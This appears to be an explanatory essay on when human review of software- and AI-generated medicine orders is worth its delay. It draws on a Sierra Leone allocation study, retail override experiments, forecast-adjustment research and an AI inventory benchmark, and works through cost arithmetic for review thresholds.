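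The preprint *Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning*, by Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, describes the system that replaced the Excel tool. The system uses monthly records of stock and use, which contain an average of only 28 reliable figures for each medicine at each clinic. That is too few for separate forecasts, so the researchers trained a random forest, a model that averages the results of many decision trees, on data from all the clinics together. They left out months in which a clinic had run out of stock, so that stockouts would not make demand look lower than it was.

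Poorer clinics tend to have the most gaps in their records. To avoid sending them too little, the system also estimates need from the number of women and children living within reach of each clinic, using census figures, satellite images and travel times. Training gives extra weight to clinics likely to run short, because a forecasting error matters more there than at a clinic with plenty of stock.

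The software then decides who gets what. For each medicine, it tries to make the total unmet need as small as possible:

unmet need = the sum, over all clinics, of max(need − stock on hand − allocation, 0)

Because need is uncertain, the software draws many possible values for each clinic from its forecasts, then divides the available stock to minimise the average total shortfall. Suppose two clinics with empty shelves need 100 and 50 packs, and the agency has 120. If each gets 60, the larger clinic is 40 packs short and the smaller has 10 left over. If they get 75 and 45, the total shortfall drops to 30, the least possible with 120 packs.

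The agency's managers and the district pharmaceutical managers reviewed the allocations before they became final, and the district managers could override them.

In May 2023 the government introduced the system in five randomly chosen districts. It had already fixed the supply for the other 11, so the five could not gain by taking stock from them. Chung and colleagues compared 312 clinics in the five districts with 746 elsewhere. They weighted the other clinics and the earlier quarters so that the comparison group followed the same trend as the five districts before the change. After the change, patients' consumption of the medicines was 19% higher than the comparison predicted. A simpler method gave 21%. Stockouts also fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

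As the preprint describes the calculation, the 19% is a rise in an average score, so patients did not necessarily receive 19% more medicine. Clinics use some products by the thousand and others by the dozen, so the researchers converted each clinic's use of a product into a score, the number of standard deviations above or below the product's average. Suppose clinics use 100 packs of a product on average, with a standard deviation of 100. A rise in the score from 0.50 to 0.595 is a 19% increase, but use rises only from 150 packs to 159.5, or about 6%.

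*Nature* published the study in 2026. Two later accounts, the summary filed with the study's data (*Data from: Improving access to essential medicines*, 2026) and Penn Today's *Transforming Health Care Logistics With Low Cost AI*, give the same main figure but smaller values for two others.

| | Preprint | Accounts of the *Nature* version |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in consumption in the five districts | 19% | 19% |
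| Rise at under-served clinics | 44% | 32% |
| Women and children covered nationwide | 3.7 million | 2 million |

None of these figures measures the effect of review, because the experiment compared the old software with the new, and officials could change the allocations under both. No district received the software's allocations unreviewed. In a test on past data with tight supply, Chung and colleagues calculated that their method would have left 98% less unmet need than the Excel tool, so the district managers had good reason to distrust the tool's allocations. But the test did not include the managers' changes, so it can't show how much of the tool's error they were already correcting.

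The experiment also tested allocation, not buying, so no reviewer had to judge whether the total was right. When the agency had too little stock at the end of 2023, the government made no allocation.

### Did changing the allocations do harm?

The preprint also reports a 36% rise in the three districts that followed the software most closely. That figure doesn't show that an agency's officials should stop changing the software's numbers.

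Chung and colleagues measured how much the quantities of medicine clinics received differed from the software's recommendations. The average difference was zero in Tonkolili, about 3% in Falaba, 4% in Karene, 7% in Kono and 11% in Pujehun. They counted the first three districts as compliant. They think logistics and communication problems probably caused the larger gaps in Kono and Pujehun, at a time when a presidential election was delaying deliveries. This measure counts a short delivery the same way as a pharmacist's deliberate change to the quantity.

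The 36% is also an indirect estimate of what happened in the three districts. It comes from an instrumental-variable method, which divides the effect of giving a district the system by how much this raised the chance of compliance. In the preprint, that increase is 0.447, so an average effect of about 0.16 becomes 0.36. The calculation assumes that Kono and Pujehun gained nothing from the system, although they followed its recommendations fairly closely. If they did benefit, the method counts their gain as part of the other three districts' gain.

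The "36%" may also be in the wrong units. The preprint's table gives the result as 0.362 on the standardised scale, which looks like the source of the figure. If so, the result is 0.36 standard deviations and can't be compared with the 19%. An ordinary regression in the same table, without the rescaling, gives a slightly negative figure for the compliant districts (−0.045).

Even a correct comparison would not explain why some districts complied. Districts with good roads and well-organised stores might both follow the plan more closely and serve more patients. Later data can't answer this, because every district reported full compliance from the next quarter on. To find out whether overrides do harm, the agency would have to record each proposed change and its reason, then let a random half of the changes take effect.

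### Changing a decision and changing a forecast

Car-parts retailers have run experiments much closer to this. The two large ones measured the effect on profit of letting merchants, the employees who manage a range of products, change the software's proposals, and they found opposite results.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) describes a company whose software recommended withdrawing products from particular stores, and whose merchants could decide to keep them there. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, raising it for products whose sales were still growing but lowering it for mature and declining ones.

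In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), merchants changed the sales forecast instead, and an algorithm then worked out how much stock to hold. Their changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving the products to the software. The study covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products, according to the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele.

Part of the explanation may be that people do better when they edit forecasts and leave the decisions to software. When a merchant raises a forecast, the algorithm still weighs the cost of a shortage against the cost of surplus stock. A merchant who keeps a product on the shelf overrules both the forecast and that calculation.

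But the merchants' tasks also differed. In 2020 they reviewed only products the software had recommended dropping, and they may have found it hard to drop something they had chosen to sell. In 2025 they worked on a wider range of products. The software may also have differed in quality, and a person can improve a poor forecast more than a good one. A company could separate these causes by randomly assigning similar products to three groups: merchants would change the forecast in the first, the final order in the second, and nothing in the third.

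The two experiments do agree that merchants helped with growing products, for which past sales are a poor guide. In 2025, the average squared error of the forecasts for these products was 5.98 when the software worked alone and 2.35 when merchants could change the forecasts. For established products it was 2.26 and 2.25, so merchants made almost no difference to accuracy. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were growing. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a medicine that doctors have just started to prescribe because the national guideline changed.

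The gain in profit was also very uneven. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by gross margin, here the total profit each product had earned in the previous year. The top tenth accounted for 66% of the gain from merchants' changes, and the top fifth for 97%. If merchants had reviewed only the top three tenths, the gain would have been about 7% larger than from reviewing everything, because their changes to some of the less profitable products lost money. A medicine buyer shouldn't copy this ranking, since a cheap antibiotic may save more lives than an expensive drug. But the result suggests that reviewing every order can be worse than reviewing only some, even before counting the reviewers' time.

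Kesavan and colleagues also show when a reviewer makes forecasts less noisy. If a forecast's error is the forecast minus actual demand, then:

variance of the final error = variance of the software's error + variance of the change + 2 × covariance of the two

The covariance is negative when reviewers lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low. But each change also adds noise, because reviewers rarely correct by exactly the right amount. So review reduces the variance only if the covariance is below minus half the variance of the changes. In the 2025 experiment, the changes added 2,361 to the variance and the covariance term removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,768.

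The same condition shows roughly how much a reviewer needs to know. If the changes are typically as large as the software's own errors, the correlation between changes and errors must be below −0.5 for review to help. If the changes are half as large, it must be below −0.25. A reviewer who is right slightly more often than wrong can therefore make the forecast worse by changing it too much. If the reviewer has no useful information, the correlation is zero and the changes only add noise.

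### Raising and lowering the forecast

Companies have kept records for decades of the changes people make to software forecasts, which gives researchers far more data than experiments do. The changes weren't randomly assigned, but the records include the software's forecast, the person's revised forecast and what customers then bought, so researchers can check which forecast was closer.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) has the largest collection of forecasts, about 147,000 from six earlier studies. People's changes to the forecasts typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering one usually made it better, especially when the reduction was large.

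An earlier study of more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), found a similar difference between raising and lowering forecasts. On average, changes improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. A large change often has a reason behind it, such as a big customer leaving, while a small one may be little more than habit, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the advice to make modest changes. Each small change made without information does only a little damage, but the damage can add up because a planner may make thousands of them.

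Raising a forecast may fail so often partly because of optimism. Sales staff may hope for growth, or managers may want the forecast to match a target. People may also raise the forecast to avoid running out. That can be a sensible aim for a medicine, but the forecast is the wrong place for it if the ordering rule already includes a safety stock. In the earlier antibiotic example, a reviewer who expects patients to use 100 vials a day but enters 120 "to be safe" raises the reorder point from 900 to 1,080 vials and the target from 3,000 to 3,600. The hospital then holds extra stock on top of its safety stock, and the next person to look at the record can't tell how much of the 120 is expected use.

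Accuracy may be too harsh a test of upward changes to medicine forecasts. It counts 300 vials too many and 300 too few as equally bad, although too few may leave patients untreated. A buyer who wants more protection can openly raise the safety stock and keep the forecast as a best estimate.

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, looked at medicines specifically. Their data came from a multinational drug company between 2004 and 2006, and they analysed 774 products and more than 18,000 changes to monthly sales forecasts. They compared each change with the correction that was actually needed:

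β = (revised forecast − software's forecast) ÷ (actual sales − software's forecast)

Suppose the software forecasts 3,000 vials and customers buy 3,300, so the forecast is 300 too low. β is the reviewer's change divided by that error. If the reviewer adds 300 vials, β is 1 and the corrected forecast is exactly right. Any β between 0 and 2 means the reviewer improved the forecast, and a negative β means the reviewer moved it in the wrong direction.

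| Revised forecast | β | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 0.67 | 100 |
| 3,500 | 1.67 | 200 |
| 4,000 | 3.33 | 700 |
| 2,600 | −1.33 | 700 |

Only 49% of the changes made the forecast more accurate. In 25.4% of cases, the change more than doubled the software's error, which Petropoulos and colleagues call a "big loss". The company's managers left only about 2% of the forecasts unchanged. They might have done better by changing forecasts only in months when they had new information.

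The managers did not learn much from their mistakes either. In Petropoulos and colleagues' counts, a big loss followed about 33% of big losses but only 23% of better months. Managers who had forecast far too much one month were more likely to raise the next forecast sharply again. The researchers considered whether the managers were expecting an event that had come late, but found no sign of this in the sales figures. They think the managers probably kept relying on poor information, or misreading it, even after this had led to bad forecasts.

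These were forecasts of a manufacturer's sales, not hospital orders, and the software and data are about twenty years old. The company may also have had reason to prefer high forecasts, because running out of a drug usually costs it more than holding extra stock. Still, about 42% of the changes were downward, and a general wish for more stock would not explain occasional very large changes in both directions.

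Correcting reviewers' numbers for their usual bias may be an easy way to improve the orders. Fildes and colleagues found that this kind of correction made people's revised forecasts more accurate. For example, if a planner's forecasts have been 10% too high on average, the software could reduce the next one accordingly. A medicine buyer would have to tell reviewers about the correction, because a reviewer who noticed the software lowering their numbers might start adding more to compensate.

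### Approving each order or giving occasional guidance

Older forecasting software used little besides past sales data, so a person with outside knowledge could easily add useful information. A language model can read a product description, apply general knowledge such as the fact that swimwear sells in summer, and perhaps detect that a delivery never came. This could leave less for a reviewer to add. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, first with software alone and then with people.

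InventoryBench tests the software on 1,320 simulated ordering problems. Demand is invented in 720 of them and comes from the fashion retailer H&M's sales data in the rest. Orders arrive at once, after four periods, or after an unpredictable delay. When the delay is unpredictable, a quarter of orders on average never arrive, and the buyer gets no warning. The score is the profit earned as a share of what a buyer would earn by meeting all demand without holding leftover stock, so 1 is the practical maximum.

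Baek and colleagues compared a conventional inventory rule with a language model and with two combinations of them. These are the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the model:

| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional rule alone | 0.445 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 |
| Model estimates demand, rule sets the order | 0.501 |
| Rule proposes an order, model can change it | 0.538 |

The 95% margins of error are just under ±0.02. However, the ranking of the methods depended on the problem. When demand varied around a steady average, the rule alone scored 0.802 and the model alone 0.653, partly because the model sometimes treated random variation as a pattern. When demand rose steadily, the model scored 0.749 and the rule 0.626. When orders could go missing, the rule's score fell to 0.154 because it kept counting lost orders as stock on its way. A model that could change the rule's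 proposal scored 0.385.

The model kept plenty of stock whether or not a shortage was costly, a weakness that would matter for medicines. When Baek and colleagues raised the cost of a shortage relative to the cost of surplus from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% under the rule, but only from 74% to 76% under the model alone. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on the model to treat an emergency drug differently from a skin cream.

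In the test with people, 69 participants played 187 rounds of a classroom game. Each game used sales data for one of three products. Participants could play up to three games, each with a different product and a different form of control, assigned at random. Baek and colleagues registered their predictions beforehand.

| Form of control | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone, no person | 0.376 | none, as the result is always the same |
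| Person sees the rule's proposal and sets each order | 0.466 | 0.441–0.491 |
| Model orders, person can give guidance every four periods | 0.464 | 0.446–0.482 |
| Model orders, no person | 0.482 | 0.475–0.489 |
| Person sees the model's proposal and reasons, and sets each order | 0.534 | 0.514–0.554 |

People who approved or changed each of the model's orders scored about 11% higher than the model did alone. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference in this group. Reviewing each order also clearly beat giving occasional guidance, by 0.072 (standard error 0.018).

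Occasional guidance didn't improve on the model alone. The average with guidance was slightly lower, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the game doesn't show that guidance did harm. Timing was a likely problem, because a participant who noticed a jump in demand just after a pause had to watch the model place several more orders before commenting again. The model also had to turn a written remark such as "order more for autumn" into a quantity, while a person approving an order could type the number. Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model or a better way to give guidance could narrow or reverse the gap.

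The average could be high simply because weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it, in which case nobody would do better than both the model and their own unaided play. Baek and colleagues could not observe the same person playing the same game with and without the model, so they compared the distribution of scores between groups. Suppose 70% of people would score below 0.5 even if each could take the better of their own unaided score and the model's score alone. If only 40% of people who work with the model score below 0.5, at least 30% must have scored higher with the model than either they or the model would have scored alone.

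By this method, at least 60% of players gained in one of the three games, at least 30% in another and at least 36% in the third. The intervals around these figures are wide, and the method doesn't subtract the players who lost. The average gain over the better of the two results was clear in only one game. In another, the estimate was slightly negative because the model did well by itself.

The game made it easier for people to help than it would be in a hospital. Participants looked after one product at a time, while a pharmacy buyer may have hundreds of order lines to check and may become too tired to question them. The simulated stock also did not shrink while participants decided, so taking longer did no harm. They could also see the full demand even when the shelf was empty, which a pharmacy's records do not show.

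Much stronger models are also now available than the three that Baek and colleagues tested on InventoryBench (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini), which were small, fast models even when they came out. In the simulated vending business described earlier, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol beat a conventional rule in all three of its runs. A better model might catch the lost orders that these participants caught. The game's estimate of how much people contribute is therefore probably out of date, and a buyer would have to measure this again with its own software.

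### What reviewers knew when they helped

Baek and colleagues could see when participants departed from the model's proposals. In one game, some orders never arrived, and the model did not always detect this. Participants increased the later orders, apparently because they realized the missing goods weren't coming. In another game, the product was a blazer. In summer participants ordered less than the model proposed, and as autumn approached they ordered more. They also made large changes straight after jumps in demand, although the researchers do not show that each of these changes was right.

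The hospital equivalent of the lost order is a shipment held up at customs that the software still counts as on its way. A buyer who has spoken to the supplier knows about the delay, but a reviewer who sees only a quantity and a price does not. Chance jumps in demand are harder to judge. A participant who has just seen sales double has only the same figures as the model, whereas a pharmacist can call the ward and ask whether several patients with the same infection have come in.

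The retail experiments fit this account, though neither measured what the merchants knew. Growing products have little sales history, so the merchants may well have had information that the software lacked. The merchants' changes in 2025 barely improved forecast accuracy for long-established products, which have years of sales records.

Across the 147,000 forecasts, however, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that people made good use of relevant facts the software didn't have. People seemed instead to react to cues that were of little use for predicting demand. A reviewer's years of experience are therefore a poor reason to assume that a particular change will help. It would be more useful to ask the reviewer for the fact behind the change, and to check later whether the fact was true and the change was about the right size.

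Some of what reviewers know applies to every order. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) examined five supermarket stores where managers regularly moved automated orders from busy days to quieter ones because the software did not account for the work of unpacking and shelving the goods. The researchers then built a rule based on the managers' changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock.

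In Sierra Leone, visits to clinics also helped shape the system's design before any official reviewed an allocation. In *Behind the Paper*, one of the researchers recalls that the team at first wondered whether to favour small rural clinics or to keep larger ones from running out. On the visits, they found that small clinics were often unreliable or closed, and that patients in urgent need travelled to the larger ones. Developers can build a fact like that into the software once, but news of a lost shipment has to reach a person or the software before the next order goes out.

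## When is a review worth the delay?

A review is worth the delay when the harm from the mistakes it prevents would outweigh the wait, the reviewer's time and the good orders the reviewer wrongly stops. To make this comparison, a buyer first has to know what a wrong order looks like. An order's size is a poor indicator, because when running out does far more harm than having stock left over, the right order is larger than what patients will probably need.

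### Why a correct order can look too large

The newsvendor problem described earlier has an exact solution. Let Cu be the cost of having one unit too few and Co the cost of having one too many. If the buyer adds one more vial to the order, that vial saves Cu when demand exceeds the original order and costs Co when it doesn't. The buyer should keep adding vials until the expected saving equals the expected cost, which happens when:

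probability that demand is no higher than the order = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

*Revisiting the Causes of the Pull-to-Centre Effect* defines Co, the cost of each unsold unit, as the purchase price minus what the buyer can recover for that unit. The buyer can usually recover nothing for an expired medicine, and may also have to pay for disposal.

If a missing vial costs $9 and a surplus vial costs $1, the formula gives 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9, so the best order is large enough to meet demand nine times in ten. For a hospital whose monthly demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 3,000 vials and a standard deviation of 600, that order is about 3,770 vials.

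| Order | Average shortage | Average surplus | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 vials (average demand) | 239 vials | 239 vials | about $2,390 |
| 3,770 vials (best order) | 28 vials | 798 vials | about $1,050 |

A reviewer who cuts this order back to average demand more than doubles the expected cost. Nine out of ten correct orders leave surplus vials, so leftover stock is weak evidence that the software ordered too much.

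The formula assumes that a surplus loses its value at the end of the period. *Managing inventories for perishable e-groceries*, which uses the formula as a benchmark for online grocery orders, points out that it ignores stock carried into the next period and the risk that the supplier delivers too little. For medicines, both omissions usually make the formula's answer too low. Most surplus vials with two years of shelf life will reduce next month's order, so a surplus vial costs much less than its price.

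The reviewer also can't assume that the software has weighed these two costs, because the language model Baek and colleagues tested hardly responded to them.

### What expired medicines cost

Ethiopian records give some idea of what surplus medicines cost. In *Pharmaceutical Wastage in Public Health Facilities of Ethiopia*, Bayked, Debeb and colleagues (2026) examined three years of records from two hospitals and 15 health centres in the country's northwest. The facilities wasted 4.0% of their medicines by value, nearly 98% of it through expiry. The loss came to about $235,000, or roughly $4,600 per facility a year. *Assessment of the extent and monetary loss in the selected public hospitals* reports that nine hospitals in another part of the country lost $32,453 to expired medicines over two years, or about $1,800 per hospital a year.

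Better review of quantities would have prevented only part of these losses. Staff told Bayked and colleagues that the main causes were a lack of accountability, deliveries of medicines already close to expiry, and having no way to transfer stock between facilities.

A national buyer can lose far more. The clearest recent case involves masks, gowns and other protective equipment, not medicines. In *Module 5 Report* (2026), Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, reports that British governments spent about £14.9 billion on this equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. She found that several teams bought independently without an adequate system to coordinate them, which increased the risk of buying too much.

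Letting a medicine expire can cost less than running out of it. The pharmacy director of Archbold Medical Center, a hospital system in the US state of Georgia, told Becker's Hospital Review that a hospital could sometimes let a cheap generic expire several times and still spend less than it would on a brand-name substitute during a shortage. For example, if the generic costs $10 and the substitute $50, the hospital can throw away three unused purchases and buy a fourth for a total of $40. Archbold keeps larger reserves of 50 to 70 critical drugs for this reason. It says it has avoided $1.9 million in waste and 512 stockouts, but it also introduced new tracking software, so it's unclear how much of this is due to the reserves.

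### What running out costs

The harm from a stockout depends heavily on whether patients can switch to another medicine. Pasquet, Messou and colleagues followed 1,554 adults who started HIV treatment at three clinics in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire (*Impact of Drug Stock-Outs on Death and Retention to Care*, 2010). Stockouts caused 72 patients to stop treatment for at least a month and 98 to change drugs.

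Among the 975 patients who had been on treatment for at least six months, those who stopped because of a stockout were 2.83 times as likely at any given time to die or drop out of care as those whose treatment continued unchanged (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 6.44). Patients who changed drugs showed no clear increase in risk, with a ratio of 1.21 (0.46 to 3.16). The researchers counted 26 deaths together with 94 patients who dropped out, so the study doesn't give a separate death rate for stockouts. Some of those who dropped out had probably died without the clinic knowing.

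A substitute drug doesn't always prevent harm during a shortage. In 2011 American hospitals ran short of norepinephrine, the drug doctors prefer for dangerously low blood pressure in septic shock. ECRI's *Study* (2017) summarises research on 26 affected hospitals, where the share of septic-shock patients who died rose from 35.9% to 39.6% when the drug was scarce, or about one more death for every 27 patients. The Hospitalist reports that the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, with an odds ratio of 1.2 (1.01 to 1.30). The lower end of that range is close to no effect, and the study was observational, comparing periods of shortage and normal supply at the same hospitals.

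Evidence on other medicines is harder to combine. *The impacts of medication shortages on patient outcomes*, a review of published research, found 18 studies that reported deaths, but some compared patient records while others asked doctors for their opinion.

Stockouts also cost money. *Drug stock-outs in HIV, tuberculosis, and malaria programs* (Pandey, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) reviews 56 studies, including a survey in Latin America in which 46% of HIV medicine stockouts led to emergency purchases. Such purchases are usually small and expensive. *Drug supply shortages and their perceived consequences for patients* cites a US government report that found the price of medicines in shortage rose by 16.6%. It also cites a survey in which 60% of European hospital pharmacists said they had used more expensive alternatives.

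An order that is too large can even cause a stockout, because a clinic has nothing left for patients if its whole supply expires on the same day. In *Inventory management performance of essential medicines in public health facilities*, a study of facilities in southwest Ethiopia, 35% of respondents named expiry as a reason for stockouts. Stockouts of the medicines studied lasted 24 to 44 days on average.

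### The review rule

These costs allow a simple comparison between sending an order at once and holding it for a reviewer. The rule below is arithmetic, not a published standard.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the order is seriously wrong |
| s | Chance that the reviewer catches a serious error |
| f | Chance that the reviewer blocks a right order |
| L | Loss if a seriously wrong order goes out |
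| B | Loss if the reviewer blocks a right order |
| D | Cost of the delay |
| c | Cost of the reviewer's time |

If the buyer sends the order without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, some errors still get through, some right orders don't, and the buyer pays for the delay and the reviewer every time:

expected loss with review = p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fB + D + c

Review pays when this is less than pL. Rearranging gives:

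p > (fB + D + c) ÷ (sL + fB)

In two illustrative cases, a reviewer catches 60% of serious errors and blocks 5% of correct orders. A serious error costs $1 million, a blocked correct order costs $200,000, and the reviewer's time costs $300. The review takes two days. One case is a routine order with months of slack, so the wait does no harm. The other is an emergency order with one day of slack, so the review causes a one-day stockout that costs $500,000.

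| | Routine order | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay (D) | $0 | $500,000 |
| Calculation | $10,300 ÷ $610,000 | $510,300 ÷ $610,000 |
| Review pays if the chance of serious error is above | 1.7% | 84% |
| Expected loss without review, if that chance is 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss with review, if that chance is 5% | $29,800 | $529,800 |

The same reviewer reading the same order saves about $20,000 in one case and loses about $480,000 in the other. A policy of reviewing every order above a certain value would treat both cases alike.

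Nobody appears to have measured s or f for medicine orders, and the studies of shops and forecasts suggest that both depend on what the reviewer knows. It therefore helps to see how far the routine threshold moves when one assumption changes:

| Change to the routine order | New threshold |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's time costs $3,000 instead of $300 | 2.1% |
| Reviewer catches 30% of serious errors instead of 60% | 3.3% |
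| Reviewer blocks 20% of right orders instead of 5% | 6.3% |
| A serious error costs $100,000 instead of $1 million | 14.7% |

For a large order, the reviewer's wages hardly matter. Wrongly blocked orders matter much more, and a reviewer who treats every order above average demand as a mistake will block many needed ones. The last row shows why the Ethiopian expiry figures are relevant. If the worst likely result without review is a few thousand dollars of expired tablets, a review that sometimes blocks a needed delivery is hard to justify.

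Whether to review an emergency order depends almost entirely on the cost of delay. Blocking such an order would probably cost more than $200,000, but raising the estimate to $1 million moves the threshold for review only from 84% to 85%. If the delay and the reviewer's time together cost $600,000 or more, review is never worthwhile, because reviewing even an order that is certain to be wrong would save only $600,000 on average.

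The 84% does assume that the wait is equally harmful whether the order is right or wrong. That is reasonable if the error is an extra zero, since patients still need some of the vials. If the software has ordered the wrong medicine altogether, the delivery wouldn't have helped them and delaying it does no harm. If every serious error were of this kind, D would apply only to right orders, and the threshold would fall to 46%:

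p > (fB + D + c) ÷ (sL + fB + D) = $510,300 ÷ $1,110,000

Even 46% is far above the error rate of any ordering system a hospital would want to keep using. The emergency order should therefore go out without a two-day review unless something specific looks wrong, such as a quantity equal to several years' use.

A faster check may still be worthwhile. If a pharmacist can read the emergency order within four hours, the one day of slack covers the wait and D returns to zero. Even if this quick reading catches only 30% of serious errors, review is worthwhile when the rate of serious errors is above 3.3%. British officials also shortened their checks in 2020. Hallett reports that they generally had 24 to 48 hours to check a supplier of protective equipment, but from April they had only four hours for promising offers. Sending part of the order immediately can also reduce the harm from waiting.

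### When does waiting become expensive?

If the buyer knows exactly how fast patients use a medicine and when the delivery will arrive, the cost of delay is zero until the review has used up the slack. After that, each extra day of review adds a day without the medicine:

D = (review time − slack) × cost of a day without the medicine

The earlier antibiotic order had nine days of stock and four days of slack, so it can wait four days without the medicine running out, but a five-day review causes one day without it.

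When demand is uncertain, a delay puts patients at risk sooner. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that an infection is spreading and patients will need 150 vials a day. If so, the stock would last six days instead of nine, leaving one day of slack.

| Review time | Days without the medicine if use stays at 100 a day | Average days without it, allowing for the possible outbreak |
|---|---|---|
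| 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| 2 days | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 days | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 days | 1 | 1.75 |
| 6 days | 2 | 2.75 |

If a day without the medicine costs $500,000, as in the emergency case, an expected shortage of a quarter of a day gives the two-day review an expected delay cost of $125,000. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold rises from 1.7% to 22%, although the screen still shows four days of slack. A delivery that might come three days late would have the same effect as the outbreak, because it also cuts the slack to one day.

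Buyers sometimes have to decide with little or no time to spare. In March 2020, the office of the British minister responsible for public spending expressed "deep discomfort" about the safety checks on a $20 million batch of protective equipment. It approved the purchase anyway because it had been told that only two weeks of stock remained. If delivery took three weeks, a shortage was already unavoidable, and every day of review would have lengthened it.

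Slow approval is a well-known cause of medicine shortages. Seventeen of the studies that Pandey and colleagues reviewed list purchasing failures, including delays in tendering, as a cause of stockouts. In the Latin American survey, delays in bidding accounted for 29% of the episodes in which HIV medicines nearly ran out, more than any other cause. These figures show that slow purchasing does harm, but a tender can take months, so they don't show how much harm a two-day check would do.

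Slack also does not help if another buyer may take the goods. British officials in China usually had to wait for approval from London before buying protective equipment, and Hallett found that they lost offers to other countries as a result. Medicine buyers could face the same problem in a shortage. If there is a 10% chance each day that a rival buys the goods, a two-day review has a 19% chance of losing them. If the replacement costs an extra $200,000, the expected cost of waiting is $38,000, and the threshold for the routine order rises from 1.7% to 7.9%, even though the hospital has months of stock.

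A buyer who loses the last available batch during a review may have to wait for the shortage to end, which may take much longer than the review did. In *Treatment Modifications After Drug Shortages Among Primary Care Physicians*, 61% of the 795 American doctors who had encountered a recent shortage described shortages lasting five weeks or more.

However, a dishonest seller has an incentive to claim that other buyers are waiting. The British health department lost an estimated £256 million to fraud in buying protective equipment, according to Hallett. A demand for payment today should therefore raise the reviewer's estimate of p as well as D. Before accepting that there is no time to check the order, the reviewer can check the claim separately, for instance by asking other suppliers whether the medicine is scarce.

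### Putting a price on deaths

The rule needs B and D in dollars, but the worst harm from a stockout is that patients die. One objection is that no dollar value for a death can be right. People disagree widely about what a life is worth, and a buyer could get almost any answer from the rule by choosing a high or low figure. If the figure depends on local incomes, the rule will also allow longer stockouts in poor countries than in rich ones. The number of deaths is uncertain too. The Abidjan result is compatible with anything from a 25% increase in risk to a sixfold one, and it covers patients who dropped out of care as well as those who died.

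One reply is that buyers' stocking decisions already imply a price for a missing vial. If a hospital stocks enough of a medicine to meet demand 99% of the time, and each surplus vial costs it $20, the newsvendor formula gives an implied cost of $1,980 for a missing vial. If the hospital aims for 90%, the implied cost is $180. The hospital's decision therefore depends on a figure even if it refuses to name one, but this doesn't show which figure is right.

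Often the buyer doesn't need an exact price. The rule can be turned round to find the highest delay cost at which review still pays:

D = p(sL + fB) − fB − c

With the figures above and a 10% chance of serious error, the break-even point is $50,700 of harm from waiting, so the pharmacist only has to judge whether the wait would do more harm than that. A day without norepinephrine in a busy intensive care unit clearly would, unlike a day without a mild skin cream. The method is less helpful for medicines in between, such as an antibiotic with a slightly worse substitute, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the harm exceeds $50,700.

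Another approach is to compare the patients harmed by a delay with those harmed by a wrong order. When a health system has a fixed budget, money lost on a wrong order can't buy other treatment. If a course of treatment costs $100, a $1 million mistake deprives 10,000 people of treatment. Counting courses avoids valuing patients in poor countries less, and it shows that letting a bad order through can also lead to deaths. The buyer must still decide how to weigh one likely death this week against many milder illnesses later in the year.

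Being willing to pay any price to prevent a shortage also has dangers. In 2020 the British health department set out to get protective equipment "at nearly any cost", while the Treasury tried to impose stricter controls but often lacked the time or information. Hallett accepts that getting the equipment was rightly the priority, but the inquiry recommends that health and finance departments agree before the next pandemic on how they will examine and approve emergency spending. A medicine buyer could similarly ask doctors, pharmacists and finance staff to agree on the longest acceptable wait for each critical medicine. That limit would still imply a monetary value for the harm to patients, but the staff would have time to debate it before an urgent order arrived.

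## Which orders should be held for a person?

A buyer should hold an order when something specific about it suggests a mistake, such as a quantity far above past use or a supplier the hospital has never paid. The buyer also has to hold few enough orders that its reviewers can check each one in time, because a delayed order can cause the shortage it was meant to prevent.

Designers of AI agents often use a simpler rule. In Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent hands a decision to a person if the chance of success is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set limit. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) adds cases unlike those the system has handled before, and Zhou and colleagues add actions that involve sensitive data.

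Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, applied rules of this kind to software that orders stock for supermarkets. A person must approve any order above $10,000, and the software may contact only suppliers on a verified list. In one test, the software stopped a $45,000 order until a manager approved it. But another rule requires a person to confirm every purchase order, because purchase orders are irreversible. Read literally, this makes the $10,000 limit redundant. The tests covered four scenarios. They show that the software can follow such rules, but not that the rules pick out the right orders.

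### Where the common rule fails for medicines

The price of an order is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. Whether patients survive septic shock may depend on a few hundred dollars' worth of norepinephrine, while a $50,000 monthly order for a cancer medicine may have barely changed in two years. Holding every order above $10,000 would also stop nearly everything a pooled buyer orders, since the average order on the Global Fund's platform is worth about $850,000.

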